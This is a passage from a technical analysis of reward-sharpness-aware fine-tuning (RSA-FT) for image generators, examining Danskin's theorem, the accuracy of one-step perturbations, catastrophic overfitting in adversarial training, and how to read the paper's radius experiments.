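There is a more general reason to hold a perturbation fixed, which applies when δ is the exact minimiser. Let V(θ) be the worst-case reward of the image x(θ). Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, covers functions like this one, defined as the minimum or maximum of another function. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it for a maximum. For a minimum, it requires the set of allowed perturbations to be closed and bounded, and the gradient of r(x(θ) + δ) with respect to θ to vary continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the minimum, then

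∇V(θ) = ∇θ r(x(θ) + δ*), with δ* held fixed

Anyone who has found the exact worst-case perturbation can treat it as a constant when differentiating.

The theorem requires a unique minimiser because a tie puts a kink in V. Suppose the generator has two parameters, and perturbations A and B tie for the lowest score. The gradient of the score is (1, 1) under A and (1, −2) under B. A small step along (1, 1) raises the score under A at a rate of 2 but lowers the score under B at a rate of 1. The worst-case reward is the lower of the two scores, so it falls. A step along (1, 0) would raise both scores.

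When perturbations tie, the theorem gives only the rate of change in each direction. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) states this rate as the smallest of the rates for the tied perturbations. In the example, it is −1 along (1, 1) and +1 along (1, 0). Under the straight-slope approximation, the Euclidean norm gives a single minimiser whenever g is not zero. The maximum norm gives a tie whenever any entry of g is zero, because the matching entry of the perturbation can then take any allowed value. The real reward surface can produce ties under either norm. For example, if the sample is at the centre of a symmetrical hill, the lowest points on opposite sides have equal scores.

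Researchers overlooked this condition for some time. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that, for classifiers, stepping against the gradient at any worst-case input reduces the worst-case loss. They proved that moving along the gradient raises that loss, then assumed that moving the opposite way must lower it. This is true of a smooth function but can fail at a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step increases the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Its proposed method takes the tied inputs into account, and on CIFAR-10 it made a network robust faster early in training. The standard method still did better on networks with two common components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

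A more basic problem is that the one-step perturbation usually isn't the exact minimiser, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to approximate solutions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this but notes that adversarial training works well in practice anyway. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example where a poor solution to the inner problem produces a gradient of zero, so training can't proceed.

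So Danskin's theorem justifies only the exact version of the robust objective, and only where the minimiser is unique. The one-step version must rely on the penalty argument, which doesn't require δ to be the true worst case but does require ρ to be small compared with the distance over which g changes. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) accordingly distinguishes sharpness along the gradient from sharpness in the worst direction. For a reward model, the difference between them depends on the model's curvature.

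### Perturbing the generator's parameters

RSA-FT also applies the one-step formula to the generator. The gradient of the reward with respect to θ gives a small change to the parameters,

ε = −ρw ∇θ r / ‖∇θ r‖

where ρw is a separate radius. The generator then makes a new image from the same prompt and noise with parameters θ + ε. The reward gradient, taken at those perturbed parameters, updates the original θ. This is SAM with a reward to maximise in place of a loss to minimise.

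By the same reasoning, the effect is close to subtracting ρw‖∇θ r‖ from the reward. The chain rule gives ∇θ r = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀg, so this penalty depends on how strongly the image responds to the parameters as well as on how steep r is. If r is steep only in a direction in which the generator can't move its images, the parameter penalty is zero, even though the penalty from perturbing the sample is not.

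Kim and Sim write the objective with a separate worst-case ε for every prompt and noise sample, which would require a separately altered generator for each image in a batch. Foret and colleagues avoid this in SAM by computing one ε from the average loss over a batch, or over each processor's share of it. A shared ε can't be the worst case for every example, so it is a milder test than the formula implies.

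Perturbing the parameters takes much more computation than perturbing the sample. It requires backpropagating through the generator twice, once to find ε and once to update θ, and generating a second image in between. Because SAM needs two backward passes per update, Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes over the data in their comparisons. Lee (2025), in *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning*, attributes SAM's limited use in practice to this extra computation and proposes penalising only a few critical layers. Kim and Sim train small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the generator's parameters, which saves memory, but the gradient still has to pass through the network to reach them.

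### The joint objective

The full method applies both changes at once:

maximise E[ r(x(θ + ε) + δ) ]

To first order, perturbing both the sample and the parameters in their worst-case directions lowers the ordinary reward by ρ‖g‖ for the sample and ρw‖∇θ r‖ for the parameters. This combination scored highest in Kim and Sim's tests.

The algorithm computes both perturbations from the original parameters θ. The generator makes an image x with θ, the reward gradient at x gives δ, and the gradient with respect to θ gives ε. The generator then makes a second image with θ + ε, and the algorithm adds the same δ to it. The reward model therefore scores δ on the second image, although δ points in the direction of steepest reward decrease at the first.

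This order saves computation. A single backward pass from the first score reaches the image, where it gives g, and continues to the parameters, where it gives ∇θ r. If an implementation shares that pass, adding the sample perturbation to the parameter perturbation needs no further passes:

| Training update | Generator passes, forward and backward | Reward-model passes, forward and backward |
|---|---|---|
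| Ordinary | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Sample perturbed | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Parameters perturbed | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Both perturbed | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Both, with δ recomputed on the second image | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

The saving leaves δ slightly outdated. If the reward gradient turns between the first image and the second, the predicted drop from δ shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle. A turn of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the drop, and 60 degrees leaves half. Beyond 90 degrees, δ would be expected to raise the second image's score. With a small ρw the two images should be nearly the same, but if the reward model has sharp local features, its gradient can turn quickly even over a short distance.

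## How accurate is the one-step approximation?

One gradient step finds the exact worst-case reward only if the reward gradient is constant within the radius. In a real reward model the gradient varies, so the step usually gives a reward above the true minimum, by an amount that depends on the curvature.

### The error bound

Suppose the reward gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. At distance t along a move δ, the slope then differs from its starting value by at most βt. Adding up these differences along the whole move shows that the straight-slope prediction, r(x) + g·δ, is wrong by at most ½β‖δ‖². Two limits follow:

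- The one-step perturbation has a predicted drop of ρ‖g‖, so its actual score is at most r(x) − ρ‖g‖ + ½βρ².
- No perturbation within the radius has a larger predicted drop, so no score there is below r(x) − ρ‖g‖ − ½βρ².

Subtracting one from the other gives

one-step score − true minimum ≤ βρ²

Halving the radius therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The error can come close to this limit near a saddle point, where r curves upward along the gradient and downward perpendicular to it. Where r curves downward in every direction, the one-step drop is at least as large as predicted, and the limit falls to ½βρ².

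The error is small compared with the predicted drop when ρ is much smaller than ‖g‖/β, which is the shortest distance over which the gradient could shrink to zero. Training makes this condition harder to meet because it pushes samples towards reward maxima, where the gradient is zero.

But a generator may never get that close to a maximum. Its updates stop when (∂x/∂θ)ᵀg averages to zero, which can happen while g is still large in directions the generator can't move its images. Kim and Sim don't report the size of g or the curvature during training, so we can't tell from their results how close RSA-FT comes to breaking the condition.

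The bound also needs a smooth reward model. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, have gradients that jump, so they have no finite β. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that shorter perturbations still make the linear approximation more accurate for such networks.

### Two points on one hill

Take a sample with two numbers and the reward

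r = −½(x₁² + 10x₂²)

This is a long ridge with its peak at (0, 0). It curves ten times as sharply in x₂ as in x₁, so β is 10. Let ρ be 0.1.

At (1, 0.1) the gradient is (−1, −1). The one-step perturbation adds about 0.071 to both coordinates and lowers the reward from −0.550 to −0.719, a drop of 0.169. The lowest reward within the radius is at about (1.049, 0.187), where the drop is 0.175, so the one-step perturbation achieves 96% of the largest possible drop.

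At (0.01, 0) the gradient is (−0.01, 0), so the step goes entirely along x₁, to (0.11, 0), and lowers the reward by 0.006. A move of the same length along x₂ would lower it by 0.050. One step achieves only 12% of the true drop because the reward is almost flat here, and curvature, which the gradient at a single point does not measure, determines where the lowest score is.

The ratio ‖g‖/β is about 0.14 at (1, 0.1), where the radius is slightly smaller, and 0.001 at (0.01, 0), where the radius is 100 times as large.

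The one-step result is also erratic near the peak. If the sample moves by 0.001 in x₂, to (0.01, 0.001), the one-step drop jumps from 0.006 to 0.029, although the true drop stays at about 0.05. Two almost identical images near a reward maximum could therefore get very different one-step estimates of sharpness.

### Finding a lower reward versus giving a better update

The generator's update depends on the gradient at the perturbed sample, not on how far the reward drops, so a search that finds a lower reward can produce a worse update.

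This happens at (0.01, 0). The true lowest score occurs at two points, about (0.011, 0.1) and (0.011, −0.1), where the gradients are (−0.011, −1) and (−0.011, 1). Suppose the search returns the point with positive x₂ and the learning rate is 0.01. The update moves the sample to about (0.01, −0.01), off the top of the ridge, and its worst-case reward falls from −0.050 to −0.061. The one-step perturbation gives the gradient (−0.11, 0), which moves the sample along the ridge towards the peak and raises both the ordinary reward and the worst-case reward. The exact search does worse because two perturbations tie, and Danskin's theorem doesn't guarantee an improving direction in that case.

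One step can also achieve most of the possible drop and still give a bad update. In the earlier example with r = a + 5b² and ρ = 0.2, training lowered b because the step overshot the bottom of the valley in b. The step still achieved 78% of the possible drop (0.183 of 0.233). The gradient at the true minimum is (1, 0.35), so training with that gradient would raise b.

Overshooting can trap a model as well as misdirect it. *Stability Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Kim, 2026) shows SAM getting stuck at a saddle point of the Beale function, a standard two-variable test function. Ordinary gradient descent tends to slide off a saddle along the directions in which the loss curves downward. SAM first perturbs the parameters uphill, and if the perturbation crosses the crest, the gradient on the far side pushes the parameters back towards the saddle. Momentum and batch size help reduce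 the problem.

A missed drop affects training only if its size varies from place to place. If a ridge is equally sharp along its whole length, the missed drop is the same everywhere on it, so it has no effect on which point along the ridge is best. Suppose instead that the ridge gets sharper as x₁ increases:

r = −½x₁² − 5(1 + x₁)x₂²

With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case reward is highest at x₁ = −0.05, where the ridge is 5% less sharp than at the ordinary peak. One-step training from a point on the crest is unaffected by the curvature in x₂, so it moves the sample towards x₁ = 0 instead. Near a maximum, then, one-step training does not push samples towards flatter parts of the ridge. The method is meant to provide that push, although the resulting shift would be small in this example.

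### Do more steps help?

A multi-step search recomputes the gradient after each small move and brings the result back within the radius if it goes outside. At (1, 0.1), two steps of 0.05 give a drop of 0.171, slightly larger than the 0.169 from one step.

At (0.01, 0), extra steps don't help because the gradient has no x₂ component anywhere on the ridge's crest, so every step follows x₁. A random start solves this. After a nudge of 0.01 in x₂, one step of 0.09 finds almost the whole drop of 0.050. A random start helps less with images, because in a 512 by 512 image a random nudge typically has only about 1/887 of its length along any given direction. A search may then need many steps to build up enough movement in the sharpest direction.

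Kim and Sim say in a footnote that multi-step perturbations are possible but that a single step "correlates best with generalization performance". The footnote appears in both the conference version and the longer version with supplementary material, but neither the main text nor the supplement gives multi-step results. The footnote is attached to their measurement of reward sharpness, which they compare with scores from other reward models. It concerns which measurement best predicts quality and doesn't mention generators trained with multi-step perturbations.

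The claim could still be true. The one-step drop mostly reflects the reward slope that training climbs, while a full search also finds sharp directions that the generator may never use. The one-step drop might therefore be a better indicator of reward hacking, even though it estimates the worst case less accurately. Without the data, this is only a guess.

Kim and Sim say they use one step for efficiency. That reason is stronger for the generator's parameters than for the sample, because each extra step on the parameters requires a new image.

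#### Evidence from perturbed parameters

The best recent evidence on step count concerns parameter perturbations in classifiers. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, asked why SAM works when it takes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. They plotted a classifier's loss in the plane containing the gradients at the current and perturbed parameters. The gradient at the perturbed parameters pointed closer to the highest loss nearby, but it was often inaccurate, and its accuracy varied widely during training.

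The hill example shows the same improvement. From (1, 0.1), the lowest reward lies in a direction 61 degrees from the x₁ axis. Moving against the gradient at the sample gives 45 degrees, and moving against the gradient at the perturbed sample gives 58 degrees.

Chen and Zhou proved a version of this for a loss that curves upward in every direction, which corresponds to a reward hill. Over a long enough distance, the loss rises more along the perturbed-point gradient than along the original one, and even more along some combination of the two. The proof requires that the two gradients not be parallel, so it doesn't apply at (0.01, 0), where they are parallel.

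With several steps, the path can curve so much that the gradient at its end is a poor guide to which direction increases the loss from the starting point. In a simulation on a two-variable surface, the gradient computed after two steps pointed from that position towards a nearby area of high loss. When applied at the starting point, the same gradient pointed towards a fairly flat area.

Chen and Zhou then trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of steps, shortening each step so that the total path length stayed the same. They also tested their own method, XSAM:

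| Steps per update | Test accuracy, SAM | Test accuracy, XSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.93 ± 0.11% | 81.27 ± 0.07% |
| 2 | 80.91 ± 0.10% | 81.44 ± 0.09% |
| 4 | 80.65 ± 0.26% | 81.37 ± 0.24% |

Ordinary training reached 78.55%. A single SAM step improved on that by more than two points, and extra steps gave no further gain. The drop at four steps is about as large as the reported spread, so it is weak evidence that more steps do harm.

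XSAM searches for the worst direction instead of relying on the final gradient. It uses the plane containing the line from the original parameters to the perturbed ones and the gradient at the perturbed ones. It measures the loss at a fixed distance in 20 to 40 directions within that plane and moves the parameters away from the direction with the highest loss. That direction's angle changes slowly, so XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch (one pass through the training data). Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 with SAM.

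These results are compatible with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the exact worst point is the right one to apply at the original point. If the worst point is unique and lies on the edge of a Euclidean ball around the original point, the gradient there must be parallel to the line joining the two points, since otherwise moving along the edge would lead somewhere worse. Applying that gradient at the original point is then the same update as moving directly away from the worst point. The two updates can differ at a point the search reaches after two or four steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that every extra step brings them closer. It also describes the slope of the worst-case loss, whereas Chen and Zhou measured test accuracy.

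Their findings are most directly relevant to the part of RSA-FT that perturbs the generator's parameters. The evidence that one step can fail is much stronger for perturbed inputs.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The form of adversarial training for classifiers that takes the least compute perturbs each image with a single step of the fast gradient sign method. It can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the classifier suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks partway through training but still resists the one-step attack it trains on.

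Andriushchenko and Flammarion documented a collapse around epoch 23 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under the multi-step attack had never been more than 5% higher than under the one-step attack.

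They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the radius. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The one-step approximation had worked because the loss was nearly linear around each image, and it failed when that was no longer true.

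Earlier researchers had found that a random start before the step helped, and thought that it did so by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by comparing several ways of training at the same radius:

| Perturbation during training | Accuracy under a 50-step attack with 10 random starts |
|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no early stopping | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255, early stopping | 36.4% |
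| One step of 7/255, early stopping | 45.4% |
| Random start, then one step of 10/255, early stopping | 45.6% |
| Ten steps | 50.5% |

After the random start and the longer step, the method cuts each change back to at most 8/255, so the perturbation's average Euclidean length is about the same as that of a plain 7/255 step. The plain 7/255 step worked almost as well, so they concluded that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which reduces the second-order error. Random starts raised the largest radius that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but training still collapsed at 10/255. Two-step training also collapsed, but only at larger radii.

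The collapse occurred even in a classifier with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that strongly amplified faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes poor alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with the plain one-step method.

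### Later explanations

Later work supports the link between curvature and the collapse but makes the cause less clear. Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a small five-layer network at 16/255. Robustness kept rising after gradient alignment had dropped considerably. It fell later, then recovered while alignment was close to zero. High alignment did prevent the fall, so it may be sufficient but not necessary for avoiding a collapse. The network was much weaker than a ResNet-18, and the test used only 1,000 images.

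Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused the collapse deliberately by adding a faint pattern to every image, different for each class. At radii of 4/255 and 6/255, the network trained normally on the original images but collapsed when the pattern was about as strong as the allowed perturbation. The network used both the pattern and the original picture before the collapse, and only the pattern afterwards. They describe the collapse as a shortcut that lets the network keep an easy but fragile feature. They also note that an earlier method avoided the collapse with larger perturbations, which is evidence that perturbation length is not the whole explanation.

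Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that a collapsed classifier may resist only certain step lengths. One classifier trained at 8/255 did well against steps of 6/255 along the training direction but badly against steps of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, after the usual symbol for the radius. They attribute it to steps of fixed length, which test the loss only where they land, not at the points in between. Some steps lower the loss they are supposed to raise, and these become more common around a collapse.

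Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a classifier every 100 batches to examine its collapse. In one interval, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the parameters gradually from an average of their recent values to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss changed so little, minimizing it would do almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

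The direction of the training attack began to diverge from that of a multi-step attack 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, and the cosine between them dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. Testing with a weak three-step attack would have been misleading, because accuracy under it rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was succeeding against the model.

### What changes when the reward model is frozen

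The classifier's form of collapse can't occur in RSA-FT, because training can't bend a frozen reward model to defeat the one-step perturbation.

Training could still push the generator toward images for which one step underestimates the worst-case drop in score. The training objective is the score after one step, so it rewards any image whose score stays high there, even if a different perturbation within the radius would lower the score much further.

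Suppose r oscillates along some direction with amplitude 0.1 and a period equal to the radius ρ. A step of length ρ along that direction passes through a trough and returns to the starting value of r. The measured drop is zero, although the true drop can be as large as 0.2. An image in a region where r is correct and smooth would show a small drop, and so look less robust than the image on the ripples. Epsilon overfitting in classifiers is similar, except that training the classifier creates the ripples. With a frozen reward model, the ripples would have to exist already, and the generator would have to produce images that land on them.

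Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens. Kim and Sim say that RSA-FT remained stable in their experiments, unlike adversarial training, and leave further analysis for future work. Stable training is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the one-step perturbation stayed accurate. In Pan's classifier, the training loss showed almost no sign of the collapse, which became clear only under a stronger attack.

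### How to check the approximation

The most direct check is to compare the one-step drop with the drop from a strong multi-step search on the same images. The classifier test with 50 steps and 10 random starts is a reasonable template. It would take 500 forward and backward passes through the reward model per image, but the generator would make each image only once, so testing a few hundred images at several points in training should be feasible. If one step found 90% of the multi-step drop early in training and 20% later, the generator would have started making images for which the approximation fails. A small gap would be less conclusive, because even a long search can miss the true minimum.

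Cheaper checks use quantities that training already computes:

- **Step alignment.** Teymourian and colleagues take the cosine between the gradient before the step and the gradient after it, a measure they call PertAlign. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the one-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated.
- **Prediction error.** Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measure the difference between the actual change in loss and the straight-slope prediction. In their experiments, this error rose abruptly as the classifier collapsed. For a reward model, the equivalent is to compare the actual one-step drop with ρ‖g‖.
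- **Steps in the wrong direction.** If the perturbed image scores higher than the original, the step has failed outright. Under the smoothness assumption this can happen only when ρ is greater than 2‖g‖/β.

Step alignment is closely related to the error bound. For short steps, Teymourian and colleagues proved that

1 − cosine ≈ ½ρ²‖h‖²

where v is the direction of the step and h is the part of Hv/‖g‖ at right angles to the gradient. The length of h can't exceed β/‖g‖, so the misalignment is at most about ½(βρ/‖g‖)². If the radius is much smaller than ‖g‖/β, the gradients must be well aligned. The reverse isn't true, because the formula includes only the curvature that the step meets along its own direction.

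The two points on the hill show why this matters. The random-point row averages over moves of length 0.1 in every direction.

| Check | At (1, 0.1) | At (0.01, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the true drop found by one step | 96% | 12% |
| Step alignment | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Alignment with gradients at random points | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Actual one-step drop divided by predicted drop | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Drop from many steps, starting at the sample | 0.175 | 0.006 |
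| Drop from many steps, after a random start | 0.175 | 0.050 |

Step alignment is perfect at the point where the one-step approximation is least accurate, because the step runs along the ridge and misses the sharp curvature beside it. A multi-step search from the sample fails for the same reason. Random-point alignment, the prediction error and a search from a random start all reveal the problem. The point on the crest is a special case, since moving the sample by 0.001 in x₂ lowers step alignment to 0.78. But training pushes samples towards crests, so high step alignment doesn't prove that the approximation is accurate.

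Step alignment can be computed without extra passes through the reward model only when RSA-FT perturbs the sample alone. In the full method, the second gradient comes from a new image generated with perturbed parameters, so a low cosine between the two gradients could be due to the change of image rather than the curvature of r. Separating these effects would take one more forward and backward pass through the reward model.

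Another check, suggested by epsilon overfitting, is to score the image at a quarter, half and three quarters of the radius along the step. This needs only forward passes. If an intermediate score is well below the final one, the full step has passed a lower-scoring point.

If these checks found a problem, some remedies for classifiers wouldn't carry over. GradAlign changes the network to make its loss closer to linear, which is impossible when the reward model is frozen. Changing the step is still possible. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, draws step lengths at random and lowers their upper limit when recent gradients suggest strong curvature. A similar rule for RSA-FT could shorten δ as images approached a reward maximum, but it would also weaken the penalty on steepness.

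## What does the size of the perturbation change?

If the radius ρ is too small, the generator learns almost what it would have learned without a perturbation. If ρ is too large, good images get low scores, and the reward gradient no longer shows where the lowest nearby score is.

### Two ways to get the radius wrong

Ordinary training uses the reward gradient g at the image, while the perturbed version uses the gradient a distance ρ away. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the two differ by at most βρ. As a share of the original gradient, that is

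βρ/‖g‖

If this ratio is 0.001, the perturbation can't change the update by more than 0.1%. In the earlier example with r = a + 5b², a radius of 0.05 reduced the slope in b from 1 to 0.65, but a radius of 0.001 would reduce it only to 0.993.

The error of the step is at most the same ratio, βρ/‖g‖, times the predicted drop. A radius small enough to guarantee an accurate step therefore also guarantees a weak effect on training. The ratio probably has to be at least 0.1 for the perturbation to affect training much. If the ratio exceeds 1, the gradient can reverse, as the slope in b did at a radius of 0.2. A fixed radius can't keep the ratio between 0.1 and 1 for every image, because ‖g‖ shrinks as images approach a reward maximum.

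A large radius does harm even when the search finds the exact minimum, because the search can reach images that are actually worse, and their low scores are not evidence against the original. Differences between images' worst-case scores can also disappear, as they did in the three-bump example once the radius covered every bump.

### The radius test

Kim and Sim tried three values of ρ, each ten times the one before. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune, using HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, as the training reward. They then scored the results with HPSv2.1 and with two reward models that played no part in training. The first row below is the unperturbed DRTune run from their main results:

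| Sample radius ρ | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| 0.001 | 31.29 | 22.391 | 1.185 |
| 0.01 | 31.50 | 22.402 | 1.196 |
| 0.1 | 31.20 | 22.245 | 1.171 |

A radius of 0.01 gave the best score on all three measures. A radius of 0.1 did worse than no perturbation on HPSv2.1 and PickScore, and 0.001 did very slightly worse on HPSv2.1.

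The gap between the best and worst radius, 0.30, is less than half the gap between two early versions of SDXL, which score 30.63 and 31.34 on HPSv2.1. These scores come from the public repository for *HPS v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which lists 22 generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 25.35 there, and version 2.0 scores 26.38.

Kim and Sim ran a parallel test of ρw, the radius for perturbing the generator's parameters:

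| Parameter radius ρw | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| 0.001 | 31.56 | 22.40 | 1.189 |
| 0.01 | 32.01 | 22.48 | 1.207 |
| 0.1 | 31.65 | 22.39 | 1.182 |

Here every radius beat the unperturbed run on every measure, and 0.01 was again the best of the three.

### Is the method insensitive to the radius?

Kim and Sim conclude that RSA-FT is not very sensitive to the size of the perturbation over a wide range. In absolute terms that's fair, since a hundredfold change in ρ moved the HPSv2.1 score by only about 1%. But perturbing the sample at the best radius raised the score by only 0.19, and moving from the best radius to the worst lowered it by more than that. The claim is better supported for parameter perturbation, where the worst radius still kept 0.25 of a 0.70 gain.

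Both tests give one score per setting, with no repeated runs and no margin of error, and two comparisons suggest that chance could matter.

If the smallest sample radius, 0.001, is too small to affect training, its scores should match those of the unperturbed run. The HPSv2.1 score nearly matches, but PickScore is 0.06 higher and ImageReward is 0.023 higher. Those differences are most of the improvement at a radius of 0.01, which was 0.07 on PickScore and 0.034 on ImageReward. Either a radius of 0.001 has a real effect, or two nearly identical runs can differ by almost as much as the improvement attributed to the perturbation.

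With both radii at 0.01, the full method scored 31.86 on HPSv2.1, 22.41 on PickScore and 1.212 on ImageReward, using the same generator and prompts. The parameter test at 0.01 scored higher on HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Kim and Sim's description suggests that the sample perturbation was off during that test, in which case adding it lowered those two scores. If it was on, both results come from the same method, and the 0.15 difference on HPSv2.1 is unexplained.

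The grid is also coarse. Neighbouring values differ by a factor of ten, so the best sample radius could be 0.003 or 0.04. Kim and Sim chose the radii on the HPSv2 test prompts, which they also used for their main results. With only three candidates, this probably inflates the results very little, but the differences being compared are also small.

They also point out that the same radii gave consistent gains when training combined two or three reward models. This is some evidence that a radius can carry over from one reward to another, but it doesn't show how other radii would have performed.

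### How big is 0.01 in pixels?

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels contains 3,145,728 numbers. If 0.01 is the Euclidean norm of the change to one such image, the root-mean-square change per number is

0.01/√3,145,728 ≈ 0.0000056

An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each number as one of 256 levels, which are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation here is about 700 times smaller than that gap, the smallest change the file can record. One-step adversarial training of classifiers often lets each number change by up to eight levels, roughly 5,600 times the perturbation here, so the evidence on catastrophic overfitting comes from much larger perturbations.

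That conversion depends on details that the paper leaves out:

- **Pixel scale.** Kim and Sim don't state the range of the pixel values. If the numbers run from −1 to 1, as they often do inside image generators, one level is twice as wide and the perturbation is about 1,400 times smaller.
- **Image or batch.** The formula divides by the gradient norm of a single image, but the paper doesn't state whether the implementation does the same or uses one norm for a whole batch. In the Stable Diffusion 3 runs, four processors shared a batch of four images, so the two would be the same if each processor worked separately. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs put 32 images on two processors. One norm over 16 images would give each image a typical radius of 0.0025, with longer steps for images where the reward is steeper.
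- **Pixels or compressed image.** Stable Diffusion 3 denoises a compressed version of the image, with 262,144 numbers, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Kim and Sim call the perturbation an image-space one, which suggests pixels, but they use the same symbol for the output of denoising and the input to the reward model.

Kim and Sim don't appear to have released code that would settle these points.

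The precision of the arithmetic also matters. Developers often run parts of a network in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0000056 to 0.6 leaves it unchanged. The paper doesn't give the precision, but if the images were in that format, rounding would have erased most of the perturbation.

### How steep would the reward have to be?

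HPSv2's raw score measures how closely its encoding of the image matches its encoding of the prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so one reported point is 0.01 on the raw scale. The predicted drop for a radius of 0.01 is 0.01 × ‖g‖, which equals one reported point when the gradient norm ‖g‖ is 1.

The same calculation for other radii, with pixel values from 0 to 1, gives:

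| Radius ρ at 1024 by 1024 | Typical change per number | Share of one 8-bit level | Gradient norm for a one-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00000056 | 1/7,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000056 | 1/700 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.000056 | 1/70 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.0039 | 1 | 0.0014 |

A gradient norm of 1 would mean a very steep slope. If the slope stayed constant, a move of length 1.3 would lower an image's score from 0.3 to −1, the lowest possible, while changing each number in the image by less than a fifth of one level. The earlier hypothetical gradient, with every entry equal to 0.0001 in a 512 by 512 image, has a norm of about 0.09. With that gradient, a move of length 0.01 would lower the score by 0.09 of a point.

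The perturbation can be useful even if it lowers the reward only slightly, because the update depends on the gradient. But to change the update by a tenth, the perturbation would have to change the gradient by a tenth while moving the sample by only 1/700 of the smallest change an image file can record. A network's gradient could change that quickly, and Kim and Sim could check whether it does by measuring step alignment.

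The poor result at 0.1 is also puzzling on this reading. A change of 1/70 of a level can't make a picture look worse, so the search can't have been penalising good images for being close to bad ones. The reward gradient may be so rough that even this step overshoots, or the difference may be chance. It's also possible that 0.01 was the change per number. The three radii would then be about a quarter of a level, two and a half levels and 25 levels, and it wouldn't be surprising if the middle one did best. But the published formula doesn't support that interpretation, because it gives the whole perturbation a length of ρ.

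### Choosing a radius

A distance of 0.01 is hard to interpret for a new reward model or image size. The predicted drop, ρ‖g‖, is easier to judge because it is in the same units as the reward.

If the perturbation lowered every image's reward by the same amount, it wouldn't change which images the generator should prefer. A developer should therefore compare how much the predicted drop varies between images with how much the reward varies. Both have to be measured across images for the same prompt, since *HPS v2* warns that its scores aren't comparable across prompts.

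Suppose that several images per prompt have rewards with a standard deviation of 0.01 and gradient norms with a standard deviation of 0.02. At ρ = 0.05, the predicted drops have a standard deviation of 0.001, a tenth of the rewards' standard deviation, so differences in steepness would change the ranking only when rewards are close. At ρ = 0.5, the two standard deviations are equal, and a steep image could rank below one with a clearly lower reward under r. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on a reward model, and it gives only a starting point. The developer would still need to check that the gradient reliably predicts the drop over the chosen distance, and that the step doesn't concentrate a visible change in one small patch.

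The radius ρ should change with the pixel scale but not with the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies g by ten, but the formula divides by ‖g‖, so the perturbation stays the same. Changing the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles every distance, so ρ should double too.

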